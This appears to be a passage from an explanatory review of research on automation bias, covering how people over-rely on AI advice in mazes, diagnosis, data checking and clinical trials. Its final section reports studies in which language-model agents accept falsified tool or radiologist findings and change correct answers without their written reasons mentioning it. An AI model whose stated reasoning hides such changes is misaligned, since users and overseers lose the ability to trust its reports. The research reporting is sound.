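Explanations did badly in the meal experiment, but they can work if they make checking easy. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the benefit of a correct answer against the verification cost, which is the time and effort needed to find out whether a piece of advice is right. In simplified form, advice is worth checking when

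chance that it is wrong × gain from correcting it > verification cost

Checking an AI's explanation of a food photo takes about as much effort as judging the food oneself, so the explanation gives people little extra reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time.

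In the first experiment, with 340 participants, some people saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. In large mazes (50 squares by 50), people who saw the route agreed with wrong suggestions less often. Highlighting made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes but not in the small ones, which people can easily solve alone.

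Explanations that were hard to use did not help. When the route was explained as a written list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. Another explanation was much easier to use because the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw it followed a wrong suggestion, though that group had only 15 people.

Extra detail that does not expose the error is not enough to make people check. Half of Kupfer's recruiters saw a single percentage for each applicant on the overview, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw separate ratings spent longer on the overview but did not open more of the underlying information or choose better applicants.

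Rewards also mattered. In another maze experiment, with 114 participants, people agreed with wrong suggestions less often when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a check that always finds the right exit is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. At the researchers' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, a participant would earn 10 cents in about 30 seconds and 0.2 cents in less than one second.

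Skitka's scenario studies fit this theory, since students showed no overall preference for the computer when they could see the gauge readings. The theory fits less well with the people in Manzey's experiment who opened the contrary readings but did not take them in. Mazes are an unusually favourable test, because a route that goes through a wall proves the AI wrong. The explanation for a risk score or a reading of a scan will often contain nothing so conclusive, and checking it may require as much expertise as making the judgement from scratch.

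### Later tests of forcing

Partial explanations give people part of the AI's solution and leave them to work out the rest, which combines forced reflection with explanation. Researchers tested them in two experiments published in 2025, with 264 and 210 participants. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. This fits the verification-cost theory, since people have less to work out before they can check a complete solution.

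*AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. This difference by need for cognition resembles the one in the meal experiment, although forcing did help on average there.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer tasks in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a comparison group did neither.

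People who answered the assumption questions accepted flawed drafts least often, and those who answered the what-if questions did so most often. Only the difference between these two groups was significant. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption questions reduced overreliance, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions.

Their results on how often people judged the drafts correctly are hard to interpret because the raw and adjusted figures conflict. The assumption group was the most accurate in the raw figures, but after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, its odds of a correct judgement were less than half those of the comparison group. Flawed drafts also appear easier to judge than sound ones in the adjusted figures, the reverse of the raw result. A coding error that reversed the categories in the statistical model could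 explain both conflicts, in which case the adjusted results would favour the assumption questions.

Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, but those who answered them accepted flawed drafts most often. A developer who asked users to choose between the two designs would probably have ended up with the worse one.

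## What changes when the adviser is a language model?

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually have less to check it against than Skitka's students did, and less idea of how often it is wrong. The two situations differ in at least four ways:

| | 1999 flight simulation | Typical chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to check against | Gauges and a map that students knew were right | Often nothing as reliable close at hand |
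| What users know about errors | The aid was not completely reliable | Chatbots make mistakes, but not how often on this kind of question |
| Who starts | The aid announced events by itself | The user decides when to ask and what to mention |
| Form of the advice | A short instruction to accept or reject | An argument in fluent prose |

Automation bias is harder to identify when users have no gauges to check, because the term applies only if people had access to contrary evidence. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax rule could look the rule up, but that takes much longer than glancing at a gauge, and they may have asked because they couldn't judge the answer themselves. Calling it automation bias whenever someone accepts a wrong answer would blame users for errors they had little chance of catching.

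Medical writers have applied the older vocabulary to language models anyway. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious disease consultations, quotes Skitka's group and predicts that language models will lead to commission errors, such as starting HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a fungal infection. Another common worry is that fluent prose makes people more likely to defer. Sánchez considers this plausible, because confident wording can convey more certainty than an answer deserves, but found no study that tested it directly.

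### What the answer leaves out

In the flight simulations, an omission error meant missing an event because the aid did not flag it. A chatbot nearly always answers, so the closest equivalent is failing to look for what the answer leaves out. For example, a patient asks whether a painkiller is safe for someone with high blood pressure. The answer is correct about blood pressure but does not mention that the drug reacts badly with another medicine the patient takes. Checking each sentence would not reveal the problem, because every sentence is true.

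The monitoring aid also had a fixed scope, so its silence meant that nothing on the gauges or the map needed a response. The scope of a chatbot's answer depends on what the user thought to mention, and users need some knowledge of the subject to notice what is missing.

Such gaps were common in at least some older models. *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm* found that ChatGPT-4 left out relevant information in 42% of its written answers to training questions for eye doctors, and Gemini Pro 1.5 in 30%. These figures don't measure how many readers would have noticed the gaps. Experiments with physicians have focused on wrong suggestions, so there is much less evidence about this kind of omission error.

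### Trained physicians and flawed diagnoses

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI would still follow its mistakes. The trial's 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw unaltered recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

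Physicians given unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The trial's main result is the statistically adjusted gap of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which is larger than the raw gap of 11.6. Those given flawed advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

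These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians given flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the three cases where the advice was wrong. They therefore seem to have resisted the errors more often than not, although some may not have consulted the model.

The trial had no group without AI. Physicians in the flawed group saw wrong suggestions in place of correct ones, so part of the gap may come from the missing help rather than from harm done by the wrong suggestions. The trial also had no untrained group. Twenty hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong suggestions, but it may still have reduced their errors, as a much shorter explanation did for some of Skitka's students.

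### Do written explanations expose errors?

Language models can give reasons for their advice, which might help people catch mistakes or might make the mistakes more persuasive. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats for GPT-4's advice on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without GPT-4. The other three groups each saw one format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes uncorrected and added none.

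| Format | First diagnosis correct (GPT-4 alone) | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed the diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

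Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Some of the reasoning's advantage over the bare diagnosis probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after an adjustment for this, but the reasoning had no significant benefit in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Mistakes in the reasoning also made little difference. When the diagnosis was correct, radiologists followed it 94% of the time if the reasoning contained errors and 91% if it didn't. So the experiment gives little support to the idea that written reasoning helps people notice errors, or to the fear that it makes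 errors more convincing.

The list did worst, even though considering several diagnoses is standard medical practice. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases. The right diagnosis was lower on the list in three of them and missing in the other four. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. That would be the kind of omission error that chatbots make more likely. However, they did not report how often radiologists working alone made the same wrong diagnoses, and the number of cases with wrong advice differed between formats. Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so asking them which they preferred would not have identified the problem.

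### Learning from the model's mistakes

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people learn how far to trust a chatbot by watching it fail, and found that early mistakes made no clear difference to how people treated later suggestions. The 2,784 online participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the other half. Everyone then checked seven more, of which four were wrong.

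One possible reason is that people learn only from failures they notice. Participants caught 82% of errors with a misspelt or invented number and about 77% of those with a number from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules, even though the rules were on the screen. A chatbot user may similarly catch the slips but form a good opinion of answers that take expertise to judge.

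In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), the AI tool's failures were obvious. The 577 participants watched it attempt ten diagrams, then saw a summary showing that it got one, three or five wrong. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

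Bids fell by six cents, which is a small reaction. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rates, each attempt would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents. The comparison is rough because participants wrote their own instructions for the tool and the new diagrams could be easier or harder. Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the bids (23 and 25 cents) did not differ significantly. A user who sees a chatbot fail at something easy may not become much more cautious about the rest of its work.

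Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures. The study's abstract describes this as a loss of engagement, but these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% compared with 66%). The extra work made people less willing to reject figures but no worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

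People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall. But more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so people inclined to reject suggestions had an advantage. The same scepticism could lower accuracy with an adviser that is nearly always right.

### When is it reasonable to defer?

If a model is right more often than the person asking, and the person cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, following it every time gives the best results on average, even though the person will also follow every wrong answer. If researchers test only the wrong answers, this sensible policy will look like a serious failure.

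The radiologists were in nearly this situation. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, including the one that saw its step-by-step reasoning, so radiologists in that group would have scored higher by copying all its answers. They rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses but, judging by the figures, replaced well under half of its wrong diagnoses with the right one.

A better way to judge deference is to count what people gain from right advice as well as what they lose from wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) makes this possible. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose cases were deliberately difficult. In 140 consultations, the doctors saw live suggestions from an assistant built on GPT-4o. In the other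 120, the assistant ran but its suggestions were hidden from the doctors, so the researchers could tell how often doctors would have made the assistant's mistakes anyway.

| Doctor's first diagnosis | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, when the assistant was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Correct, when the assistant was wrong | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |
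| Same wrong diagnosis as the assistant | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

The second row is inferred from the study's totals. In the third row, doctors who had not seen the assistant's wrong diagnosis often reached it themselves, and the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

Seeing the suggestions raised the share of correct first diagnoses by about 18 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 18 when it was wrong. On those figures, the assistant would improve first diagnoses if it was wrong less than about half the time. The equivalent limit for the 1999 students was lower, about 20%, because they did nearly perfectly without the aid on the events where it failed, while these doctors often got difficult cases wrong alone. An adviser can be wrong more often and still help people who would make many mistakes without it.

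This estimate is based on small numbers, and the overall improvement in first diagnoses could be due to chance. But the study's main measure, whether any of up to three diagnoses was correct, improved significantly, from 62.3% to 74.6% after adjustment. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The benefit was concentrated in difficult cases. Accuracy on the main measure rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how badly the doctors did without help. This exaggerates the contrast, because some cases will have looked hard or easy by chance. Even so, it would make sense for doctors to defer more where they are weak.

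Planted errors make the average harm look larger than it would be in ordinary use. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half the cases had flawed advice, and the average loss was 11.6 points. That is about 23 points for each case with flawed advice, again assuming that the groups did equally well on the rest. If the model were wrong on one case in 20 and physicians reacted the same way, the average loss would be about 1.2 points. But physicians who rarely saw an error might check less, and then each error would do more harm.

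Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring but inconclusive. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Some patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment, and the specialist then read its report, which included possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone. A classifier trained on a sample of the specialists' notes could not identify which patients had used it, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatments.

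Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. The researchers had made copying harder by showing the report on the patient's phone, and specialists spent only about 15 seconds reading it. But the trial did not measure what happened when the report was wrong. If the chatbot usually suggested what the specialist would have decided anyway, doctors who deferred to it would write much the same notes as doctors who did not. Most of the specialists who found the chatbot useful for decisions named its preliminary diagnoses as a valuable feature, which suggests that these specialists paid attention to the diagnoses.

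Newer models have replaced the GPT-4 family used in these medical studies. Greater accuracy strengthens the case that deferring to a model is better on average, but it also makes the remaining errors harder to watch for. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%.

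Even errors scattered at random would produce a gap like this. A model that is right 97% of the time gets four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A user who checked every answer would find about one error in 33, so most checks would seem like wasted effort. The user also couldn't rely on a question's difficulty to decide which answers to check, because these models fail on some questions that people find trivial. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so their results are not an estimate of error rates in everyday use. They do show that a few correct answers are weak evidence that the model will get the next similar question right.

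### AI agents that defer to their tools

Some 2026 studies apply the terms omission and commission error to AI agents, which are language models that use other software to carry out tasks. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes, some of them false, from a code-analysis program. False assurances that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The mammogram readers in Nottingham similarly dismissed false alarms more successfully than they noticed unmarked cancers. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help, but checking each note in a separate step raised accuracy by 12 percentage points for one of two models. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy,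 Rashid and Mia, 2026), a pilot with 20 medical images, measured how often Claude models abandoned a correct answer after receiving a false finding. Claude Opus 5 did so in one of 13 cases when the finding came from a software tool and in 10 of 13 when a sentence attributed it to a radiologist. The radiologist's authority may not explain the difference, because the tool's finding also arrived in a different format and only if the model requested it. When the models switched to the wrong answer, their written reasons almost never mentioned any disagreement with the finding, so a reader would have had little sign that the answer had changed.
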